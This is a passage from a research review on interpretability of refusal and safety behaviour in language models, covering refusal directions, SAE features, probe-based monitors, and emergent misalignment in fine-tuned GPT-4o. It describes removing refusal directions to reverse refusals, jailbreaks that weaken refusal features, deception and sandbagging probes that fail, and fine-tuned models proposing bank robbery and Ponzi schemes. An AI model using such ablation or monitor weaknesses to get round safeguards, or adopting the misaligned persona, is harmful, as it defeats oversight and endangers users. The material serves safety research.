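The source of the prompts also seems to matter. The direction for CoCoNot's safety requests has a similarity of 0.72 with the direction for its indeterminate requests, but only 0.66 with the one for WildGuardMix's harmful requests, even though those are also safety refusals. WildGuardMix also supplied the harmless prompts, so its own direction contains less of whatever distinguishes that dataset from the others. Joad and colleagues had a language model label every declined prompt by topic and found that each set spanned many topics. Topic is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the datasets may still differ in style or length.

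A later study, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gave each kind of refusal its own controls. It used 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. In each group, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of a fictional person, and another asks for something it should not provide. Each of these has a nearly identical control that the model can answer. Because the two refusal directions no longer share a harmless group, their similarity would be near zero if the refusals were unrelated. The similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. These figures come from the layer where the similarity peaked, which makes the result look slightly stronger, but they are good evidence that the two kinds of refusal have something in common. The study used no SAE, so it does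 not show whether the common part consists of shared features.

### What happens when a direction is added

The steering test uses 200 prompts in four pools of 50: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refuses, harmful ones that it answers, harmless ones that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers. The model therefore starts, by construction, with 50% of harmful and 50% of harmless prompts refused. If $R$ and $O$ are those two shares, accuracy is

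$$\frac{R + (1-O)}{2}.$$

Accuracy is 50% both before steering and for a model that refuses everything. Accuracy near 50% after steering could therefore mean that steering had no effect or that it made the model refuse almost everything, so the two refusal rates have to be looked at separately.

At a strength of 100, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse 98 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88 to 100% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to turning a single knob. At lower strengths the directions are easier to tell apart. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

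| Direction added to Gemma 2 9B | Strength 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| General harmful requests | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

The near-identical results at a strength of 100 are weak evidence for a common mechanism, since any direction that can trigger refusal may trigger it everywhere if the strength is high enough. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the similarity they report is the high-strength limit. They also describe choosing the smallest strength that produces 90% refusal of harmful prompts while limiting over-refusal. Nearly all the directions reach 90% at a strength of 10, but the main results use 100.

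Comparing directions at different strengths provides better support. The direction for treating the model as a person has almost the same effect at 60 as the crime direction has at 30. The two seem to offer the same trade-off and to differ mainly in the strength needed. The direction for incomplete requests fits this pattern less well, with fewer refusals of both kinds at 60.

Gemma probably did not refuse half of the harmless prompts before steering. If it had, the figures in the first column would mean that a weak push towards refusal cut that share to between 20 and 29%, which makes little sense. An appendix table gives a measured baseline for Llama 3 8B, which refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones without steering. (The table gives its accuracy as 71%, though those rates would make it 59%.) Perhaps the responses used to sort the prompts into pools came from a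 different model or run. Without a measured baseline for Gemma, nobody can tell how much of the effect at 10 is due to steering.

The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the steered model gives. With the direction for treating the model as a person, Gemma replied that it could not help with a theft because an AI cannot act in the physical world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand and asked for more context. The classifier used to count refusals can include such replies in its count. In one case, it counted a reply as a refusal to recommend a restaurant because the model first asked what food the user's friend liked. The classifier agreed well with human annotators on clear cases, but a broad definition of refusal makes the directions look more alike.

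To check whether these reasons come from the kind of refusal and not the subject, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts behind some directions to invite another kind of refusal while keeping the same topics. When the team rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and steered with the new direction, the number of replies citing such limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites the other way raised safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and two rewrites had no effect. The team compared these results with the unsteered model. Comparing them with steering along the original directions would have been better, because it would have isolated the effect of the rewriting.

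### Choosing features by how often they fire

The same study looked for features behind these directions in SAEs with 16,384 features at each of three layers of Gemma. It scored every feature by the difference in firing rates:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\text{refused harmful prompts on which } j \text{ fires}}{\text{all refused harmful prompts}} - \frac{\text{answered harmless prompts on which } j \text{ fires}}{\text{all answered harmless prompts}}.$$

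A hypothetical feature that fires on 30 of 40 refused prompts and 4 of 40 answered ones scores $0.75 - 0.10 = 0.65$. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so a feature that fires weakly scores as high as one that fires strongly on the same prompts. "Harmful" here covers all prompts that a model should decline, including unclear ones.

This is co-occurrence evidence, like most of the searches for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison leaves out harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. This makes the contrast cleaner, but harm and refusal then always occur together, so a feature that only detects harm can score as high as one that produces refusal. Reading the features at the last token before the reply probably favours those related to the answer. The harm features that Yeo and colleagues found tended to fire earlier, on words in the request.

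Joad and colleagues then averaged the decoder directions of the ten top-scoring features for each set and steered with the average. At the highest strength tested, Gemma refused 71 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 65 to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the set. Ten features chosen by firing rate can therefore increase refusal as the original directions do, though less strongly for some sets. The results for Llama were worse. When steered with the features for help with crimes, it refused more of the harmless prompts (98%) than the harmful ones (59%), so the steering did not work as a filter.

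Random sets of features produced much weaker changes, which did not rise steadily with strength. This control suggests that the effect depends on which features are chosen, but Joad and colleagues give no figures for the random sets.

They also tried to rebuild each set's direction from its features. For each prompt, they added up the decoder directions of the selected features, weighted by how strongly each fired. They then compared the sum with the direction found without an SAE. The average similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. Some similarity is expected, because the method picks features that separate the same two groups of prompts whose averages define the direction. Repeating this with randomly selected active features would show how much of the similarity is automatic.

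The high similarities limit the possible explanations. The directions for XSTest and for treating the model as a person are about 76 degrees apart, and each rebuilt version is about 14 degrees from its original, so the two rebuilt versions must be at least roughly 48 degrees apart. Even if the two kinds of refusal use the same features, those features must be active in quite different proportions. Joad and colleagues therefore suggest that the directions are different mixtures of largely shared features.

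Yeo and colleagues trained SAEs further on chat data and found that the match also depends on the SAE's training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on chat text also reconstructed the refusal direction with fewer features, and that SAEs trained on chat text with a base model did better than SAEs trained on general text with a chat model. The division into shared and specific features could therefore change with the SAE even if the language model stayed the same.

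### The shared core and the specific tail

To measure the overlap, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each set and counted those on all eleven lists. They report 591, 517 and 421 shared features for the three layers in one set of counts, but about 880 at each layer in another. Only the smaller counts are possible. At layer 9, the lists for XSTest and CoCoNot's safety requests share only 787 features, so all eleven lists cannot share 878.

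Each pair of lists shares between 731 and 977 features. Two lists drawn at random from the whole SAE would share about 61, so the overlap is far above chance. But several parts of the design could produce this overlap even if there were no shared core of refusal features.

One possible reason for the overlap is that every comparison uses the same harmless pool. A feature that rarely fires on WildGuardMix's harmless prompts but often fires on other text will score highly in almost every comparison, even if it has nothing to do with refusal. A useful control would compare several kinds of ordinary, answered prompts with the same pool. If the resulting feature lists also shared hundreds of features, the overlap among the refusal lists would be weak evidence about refusal.

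The length of the lists also matters. For steering, Joad and colleagues found that performance peaked at around ten features and that lower-ranked ones added noise. A list of 1,000 presumably includes many features that barely distinguish the two groups. Features that tie near zero could appear on every list just because of how the software breaks ties.

The choice of token also matters. Features common to all refusals should be easiest to find just before the reply, because all these prompts have reached the same point in the chat template and the model is about to begin an answer that often starts with the same words. Earlier tokens might show more that is specific to each kind of refusal, a possibility that Joad and colleagues leave to future work.

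Son and colleagues found that safety refusals and knowledge refusals diverged most clearly in the final layers. There, the direction common to both promoted words such as "sorry", while the difference between them separated words about uncertainty from words about law and privacy. They propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. However, a classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals 80 to 86% of the time, while one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals only 58 to 63% of the time. This gap was already present in the early layers, so some information about the kind of refusal is available well before the stage at which they propose the model specifies it.

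The labels offer some support for a tail of features specific to particular kinds of refusal. Features that stood out only in particular sets include one for drawing portraits and scenery, one for transcribing audio and one for instructions on committing crimes. The shared features are harder to interpret. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the 20 prompts in a dataset that activated it most strongly, and the label often changed with the dataset. Feature 7137 was labelled as requests with missing input in the combined data, but as requests for malware and private information in the crime prompts, where a labeller will describe almost any feature in terms of crime. The feature might stand for something broader, such as a request that the model will not fulfil, or it might have several unrelated meanings.

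### Removing a direction

Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal. Adding any of the eleven directions had made Gemma refuse almost everything, but removing them had much less effect. Joad and colleagues removed each one separately from Gemma's activations and tested 227 prompts that the model normally refuses. For nine of the eleven, removal reversed fewer than 2% of the refusals. Removing the direction for refusing help with crimes had the largest effect, reversing 14%.

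This contrast does not require eleven separate mechanisms. Suppose that refusal depends on a single direction $e$ of length one, and that a direction $r$ of length one, estimated from one prompt set, has a cosine similarity $c$ with it. Adding $\alpha r$ pushes the activation by $\alpha c$ along $e$. If the activation originally contains an amount $s$ along $e$ and nothing else along $r$, removing $r$ leaves

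$$s - s\,c^2 = s\,(1-c^2).$$

With $c = 0.5$, adding $r$ is half as effective as adding $e$, but a larger $\alpha$ easily makes up for this. Removing $r$ takes away only a quarter of the refusal signal, and no setting can increase that fraction. An imprecise direction can therefore work well for causing refusals but be almost useless for preventing them.

Another test removed one direction derived from safety refusals. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts it had previously refused in each safety set and in XSTest, but still refused 34 to 45% of the prompts that were unclear or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals of unclear or impossible requests involve additional components, which is plausible for Gemma. The division was less clear in Llama, which still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests but only 11% of the incomplete ones. The team had chosen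 the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour, so Llama might not have refused all of them even before the removal.

Joad and colleagues make two claims about removal that their tables don't fully support. The first is that removing the safety direction drives over-refusal towards zero, but Gemma had answered every harmless prompt in that test beforehand, so there was no over-refusal to reduce. The second is that a direction built from a mixture of all eleven sets broadly suppresses refusal. In the appendix, such directions reversed an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen 7B. The Gemma figure is much higher than most single-set directions achieved in that model, but more than half of the refusals remained in all three models.

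Joad and colleagues say that they use the interventions to test whether the directions are relevant "rather than to establish causal mediation". The evidence for the features is even weaker. The study describes a test that sets the selected features to zero, which would have addressed whether they are necessary, but reports no result. As described, the test would also have discarded the reconstruction error.

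A null result from such a test would not have settled the matter either. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that normally dormant refusal features can take over when active ones are ablated. Suppose that feature C normally supplies a refusal signal of 3, the model refuses above 2.5, and a dormant feature D supplies 2.8 whenever C is missing. The model still refuses if only C is ablated, because D takes over, and if only D is ablated, because C is still active. A researcher testing one feature at a time would therefore miss both C, which caused the refusal, and D, its backup.

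Removing a direction from Gemma may therefore have had so little effect either because the estimate of the direction was imprecise or because backups compensated for the removal. Measuring the model's internal activity after the removal can distinguish these explanations. If later refusal features weaken but the model still refuses, it probably refuses by another route. If those features stay at their usual strength, either the removal missed most of the signal or something restored it. Recording which features became newly active would help determine which of these happened.

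## Detecting harmful requests: features compared with linear probes

To detect harmful requests, a feature only has to respond to harm reliably, including in kinds of prompt that nobody used when choosing it. The simpler tool for this job is the linear probe, which gives an activation $x$ the score

$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b.$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A dense probe has a weight for every number in the activation. A sparse SAE probe has weights for only a few features:

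$$s(x) = \sum_{i\in S} w_i f_i + b,$$

where $S$ is a set of $k$ chosen features and $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ fires. In most direct comparisons, the dense probe has done as well or better.

### The Google DeepMind test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, looked for a practical task on which SAEs might beat standard methods. They could not check directly whether an SAE's features were correct, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. They reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, SAEs should do some useful task at least about as well as the alternatives. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

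A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The 3,850 test prompts came from different sources and included toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The team made both sets harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and adding instructions to others that made the request innocuous, such as asking only how many words it contained. The test set used different jailbreaks and innocuous instructions from the training set.

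The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to generalise better than a dense probe. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the SAE had a feature, or a small cluster of features, for each. A probe limited to a few features would then have to rely on the important ones. A dense probe has many more weights, so it can fit small accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which would cause errors on prompts from other sources.

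Performance was measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The dense probe reached 1.0 on the training sources and about 0.999 on the new ones. The best single features scored lower, although one came close in some cases. Probes with five or more features nearly matched the dense probe. These sparse probes were almost perfect on the training sources, but their scores fell more than the dense probe's on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

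Some of the shortfall came from reconstruction error. When the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation, performance on held-out prompts from the training sources fell by only 0.0018. On the new sources it fell by 0.048. Choosing too few features cannot explain this loss, because a probe on the reconstruction draws on every active feature:

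$$w\cdot\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + \text{constant},$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild hardly mattered for familiar prompts but helped the probe with unfamiliar ones.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 can still make many errors in use, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, while a working monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose that harmless prompts in one dataset score between 0.1 and 0.4 and harmful ones between 0.6 and 0.9, so a developer sets the threshold at 0.5. In a second dataset, harmless prompts on sensitive subjects score between 0.6 and 0.7 and harmful ones above 0.8. AUROC is 1 in both datasets, but the monitor flags every harmless prompt in the second. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found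 that thresholds set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful.

### What the SAE was trained on

One possible reason for the poor result is that the SAEs were trained on the wrong kind of text. The team trained its first SAEs on activations from the chat model, but the text that produced those activations was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no replies written by the model.

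In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues had already shown how much this can matter. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Both had 32,768 features and the same settings, and both trained on 400 million tokens. One used general text, mostly from the web, and the other used real conversations with chatbots. To see how each SAE represented the refusal direction, they wrote its reconstruction of that direction as

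$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\mathrm{harmless}}\right) d_i,$$

where each bracket is the difference in a feature's average activation between harmful and harmless instructions. They then kept only the features with the largest differences, refitted their weights, and measured how close the sum came to the true refusal direction.

A single feature from the chat-trained SAE came closer than 32 features from the web-trained one. The usual quality measures barely indicated such a large gap. On chat text, the chat-trained SAE captured 81% of the variation in activations and the web-trained one 75%.

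The two most important features in the chat-trained SAE fired on the template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-trained SAE, the top feature often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-trained feature closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful instructions, so an SAE with a limited number of features is unlikely to learn one for such instructions.

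The researchers took the feature direction in each SAE that was closest to the refusal direction and removed it from the model. Removing the chat-trained SAE's direction prevented more refusals than removing the other SAE's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. They read some of the answers to check that the model still worked, but did not measure whether it had lost any ability. They trained only one SAE on each dataset, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

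Smith and colleagues tried the same remedy on Gemma by fine-tuning their SAEs on conversations that included the model's own replies. Single features became much better at detecting harmful intent, and the loss from reconstruction on new sources fell from 0.048 to 0.039, but the sparse probes still did not match the dense one. Training a new SAE from scratch on chat data gave similar results. Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference, so a shortage of relevant examples probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

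### Why another study found the opposite

Yeo and colleagues report that a sparse probe on refusal features detected harmful requests clearly better than a dense probe on whole activations. They found the features with an attribution search and trained both probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. They then tested the probes on a mix of plain harmful requests and disguised ones that the model had answered. The sparse probe scored 0.86 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the dense probe scored 0.68 and 0.51.

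However, the test appears to count "harmless" as the correct answer for the disguised requests, even though the users wanted something harmful. Yeo and colleagues write that a probe able to extract the refusal signal should classify these requests as harmless, and they criticise the dense probe for not distinguishing them from the plain ones. If so, we can convert their results into the share of disguised and plain requests that a probe called harmful.

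| Probe | Score in the study | Plain harmful requests called harmful | Disguised harmful requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, dense | 0.68 | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma 2, refusal features | 0.86 | 88% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, dense | 0.51 | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1, refusal features | 0.75 | 83% | 34% |

The ranking reverses if the goal is to catch harmful requests. Llama's dense probe, which had the worst score, flagged nearly all the disguised requests, while Gemma's refusal features missed 85% of them. But the test seems to have contained no harmless requests, so this result doesn't show that the dense probe is a good detector. A probe that labelled every request harmful would look just as good, and the study's random control in Llama labelled almost every request harmful.

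The refusal features also had an advantage built into the test, because it included only disguised requests that the model had not refused.

The two studies are compatible because they set different tasks. Smith and colleagues classified requests by what the user wanted, so a harmful request kept its label even when a jailbreak worked. Yeo and colleagues in effect predicted how the model would treat the request. Such a prediction could still be useful before the model answers. Successful jailbreaks weakened Llama's refusal features far more than its harm features, so a monitor that read both might detect a jailbreak from the difference between them.

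### Sparse probes on 113 tasks

A single task might happen to suit dense probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had made the front page or whether one sentence followed from another. Two of the researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the results are not fully independent.

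Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would improve results. For each of 113 tasks in Gemma 2 9B, they picked the standard method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. The SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly because some of these probes did worse on test data than the methods they replaced.

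The researchers had little reason to expect features to help when clean data was plentiful, so they tried training sets with as few as two examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half of the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. They also did worse than logistic regression, a standard dense probe, when the test text differed from the training text.

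In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French versions, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. It detected the English words rather than the broader concept that its label suggested, much like the Gemma 3 features that Karne tested in Serbian.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for features in detecting misuse of biology. That study took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they also used the highest activations, SAE probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. They then improved the dense method comparably, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage came from reading more of the prompt, which does not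 require an SAE.

The design may still be somewhat biased against features. The main tests used one layer for every task, chosen because the standard methods did best there. A concept might have its own feature at another layer but be spread over many features at this one, which would hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one.

### Finding flaws in the data

Features were more useful for finding out what a probe had learned. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. The team found that the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the final tests.

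The correction also affected the comparison, because the team trained the dense probe on data it had cleaned with the help of an SAE. Without that cleaning, the probe would presumably have generalised less well, so the reported results may understate what the SAE contributed to the project as a whole.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature for full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But they also found the flaw with a dense probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest. They point out that a second or third flaw might be easier to find with an SAE, because it gives many separate features to inspect, while a dense probe gives only one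 overall direction.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents or emails. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. This fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, and the SAE probe scored 0.838 in the same test. The two probes read different layers, but moving the dense probe to the SAE's layer barely changed its accuracy, so the layer is unlikely to explain the gap.

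To find out which features depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight after leaving out dataset $i$, $w_j^{(-i)}$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature's weight is 0.8 with all the data and 0.1 when a collection of office emails is left out, then $r_j$ is at most 0.125, and the feature was probably helping to recognise the emails. By this measure, 28 to 44% of the top features were shortcuts. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising a prompt's source was often enough to classify it. A classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time from SAE features and 89% of the time from raw activations. The features may have transferred less well partly because they encode a dataset's style so clearly.

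Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing directions that identify the dataset, but none closed the gap. The retention score was more useful for explaining individual decisions, because multiplying each feature's contribution by $r_j$ moves the shortcuts down the list of reasons for flagging a prompt.

### Whether sparse probing tests the right thing

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and announced that their team would give them lower priority. The team did not abandon SAEs, and McDougall and Conmy, who had worked on the study, later released Gemma Scope 2. But the announcement about priorities started a debate about what the probing results had shown.

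Samuel Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, objected that sparse probing does not test whether an SAE finds the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. The experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and Marks thought there had never been a strong reason to expect that they would.

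A sparse probe could show the pattern that DeepMind found, near-perfect results on familiar data and worse transfer, even if the SAE were perfect. Suppose that a model represents fifty kinds of harm separately and the SAE has one feature for each. If five kinds account for 96% of the harmful prompts in the training data, a probe with five features can detect those 96%. In new data where all fifty kinds are equally common, the same probe detects only 10%. A dense probe can give some weight to all fifty and may do much better.

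Neel Nanda, the team's senior researcher, answered that this experiment was not the only reason he had changed his mind. SAEs had disappointed on several other practical tasks, researchers had found many faults in the features, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He also thought that detecting harmful intent was important enough that failing at it counted against SAEs, whatever the cause. A small gap would not have worried him, but he took the large one to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not one of the model's own concepts or because the SAEs were not good enough to find it.

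The fifty-feature case fits Nanda's first possibility, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Marks is right that a failed sparse probe alone cannot show whether the SAE is bad or the concept has many parts. But two other DeepMind results point to faults in the SAEs. They lost information in reconstruction and improved when fine-tuned on chat data, neither of which would happen with a perfect SAE.

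Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also place the fault in the SAE. In simulations where they knew the true concepts, SAEs did badly on new combinations of familiar concepts. They kept an SAE's decoder directions and replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best sparse description of each activation, but this did not fix the problem. The same search worked almost perfectly with the true directions, so the main fault lay in the directions the SAE had learned. Their results suggest that better training could help, although none of the training methods they tried found good directions when the number of concepts was large.

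Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. His group had done this to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Marks admitted that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which made the task less impressive. He still expected the approach to help when nobody has data that separates the unwanted cue from the intended one. Another commenter doubted that such data would often be missing if researchers put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

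Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of such a test. They asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then used only the most relevant. This raised AUROC on new data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the probes had lost when applied to that data. In the "living room" task, the top-ranked feature was the one that didn't fire on French, which selecting features by label could not have revealed.

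Selection by description worked better in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), which did not use an SAE. Yoo and Skapars trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. Instead of SAE features, they used principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A language model described each of the top 100 components from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then judged whether the component would apply to deception in other settings. Using only the 19 best-rated components raised the probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. A probe using the 19 components with the most variation did much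 worse, so the improvement did not come just from using fewer directions. These results support Marks's idea that descriptions can help a probe generalise, but they also show that the directions to describe can come from principal component analysis, a much older method than SAEs.

### Monitors for deception and other uses

Dense probes have much more trouble detecting deception than harmful intent, so SAE features might be more useful for deception. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared dense activations with SAE features at the same layer of Gemma 2 27B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROC for logistic regression. The last column gives a rough upper limit, from a probe trained on each test dataset using activations recorded after a follow-up question about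 whether the answer had been deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Dense | SAE | Upper limit, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim about itself convincing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Using features instead of activations made little difference, and neither probe was reliable. On the last kind of lie, both did worse than chance: they tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The upper limits show that the activations contained more information than the probes used. For these lies, the choice of training examples seems to be a bigger problem than the choice between activations and features. The SAE had been trained on the base model, so one trained on the chat model might have done better.

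Developers who want a monitor that uses little compute therefore have good reason to start with ordinary probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks performed about as well as language-model classifiers, with a fraction of the compute. Some of these probes were more complex than a single linear score, and no one design was best on every kind of new data.

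Some results favour features. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, cite a study in which SAE features outperformed activations at safety classification, and a system at Rakuten in which SAE probes detected personal data in real traffic better than other probes. The safety result may be partly due to a weak baseline, since Kantamneni and colleagues note that the study compared features from many tokens with activations from only one.

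Mallagundla and Patel trained small networks to label the topic of each token as Gemma 3 generated it, using seven business topics such as law and healthcare. Networks that took raw activations as input had to be several times larger to do as well as those that took 150 SAE features from each of ten layers. The SAE input also stays the same size when the language model grows. However, running the SAE takes extra compute, and topics are probably easier for an SAE to capture than harmful intent.

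Detection with SAE features may also require fewer labels. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses them to flag unsafe text while a model is still writing, without labels marking individual tokens as safe or unsafe. A dense probe that judges each token usually needs such labels, or some way of inferring them from a label for the whole answer.

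## GPT-4o: persona features and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a chat model, which means training it further on a new task, can unexpectedly change how it behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, it began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The ordinary GPT-4o began with freelance work.

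After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o also suggested robbing banks, which the training data didn't mention, so the training must have changed something more general. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to look for this change. They found a feature that activates on the speech of villains and other unsavoury characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it made them less so.

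### Making misaligned models

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write roughly 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, the model wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, and others on secure and insecure code.

The team then tested every copy on 44 open-ended prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The team replaced incoherent and satirical answers with new samples so that they would not be counted as misaligned.

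Ordinary GPT-4o scored 0%, and copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. In the four fields that the paper breaks down in detail, copies trained on wrong advice scored between 56% and 71%. The copy trained on insecure code scored about 20%.

### Comparing the model before and after

Most of the searches described so far compared one model's activity on different prompts. Wang and colleagues compared two models on the same prompts, a method called model diffing. Their SAE had 2.1 million features and took its input from the middle layer. They trained it on the base model that underlies GPT-4o, using pretraining text, because they expected the concepts that shape how a model generalises to form during pretraining.

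For each feature $i$, they measured the change

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\mathrm{before}},$$

where each term is the feature's average activation on the 44 prompts, after or before fine-tuning. They averaged the change over nine misaligned models (eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code) and numbered the features by rank, so feature #1 had risen the most.

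The researchers kept the top 1,000 features and steered the ordinary GPT-4o with each one by adding the feature's decoder direction at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the length of a typical activation. For each of the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They ended up with ten features.

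The strongest of the ten features was #10. None of the nine that had risen more made the list, but #340 and #573 did. The size of the rise was therefore useful for narrowing down two million features but a poor guide to which of the remaining ones mattered. As in the Phi-3 Mini study, the final choice depended on the features' measured effects. Choosing the best of 1,000 features on the same prompts used for the final score somewhat inflates the winner's score, but steering with #10 raised the score from 0% to 57%, which luck can't explain.

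### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues call #10 the "toxic persona" feature, based on its top-activating passages and other evidence. In web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable people, such as captured German airmen joking about their attacks. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, particularly those that tell the model to play a character without rules. It distinguishes these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts and from other jailbreaks, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 respectively. Steering the model with this feature produces answers that read like those of a comically evil character.

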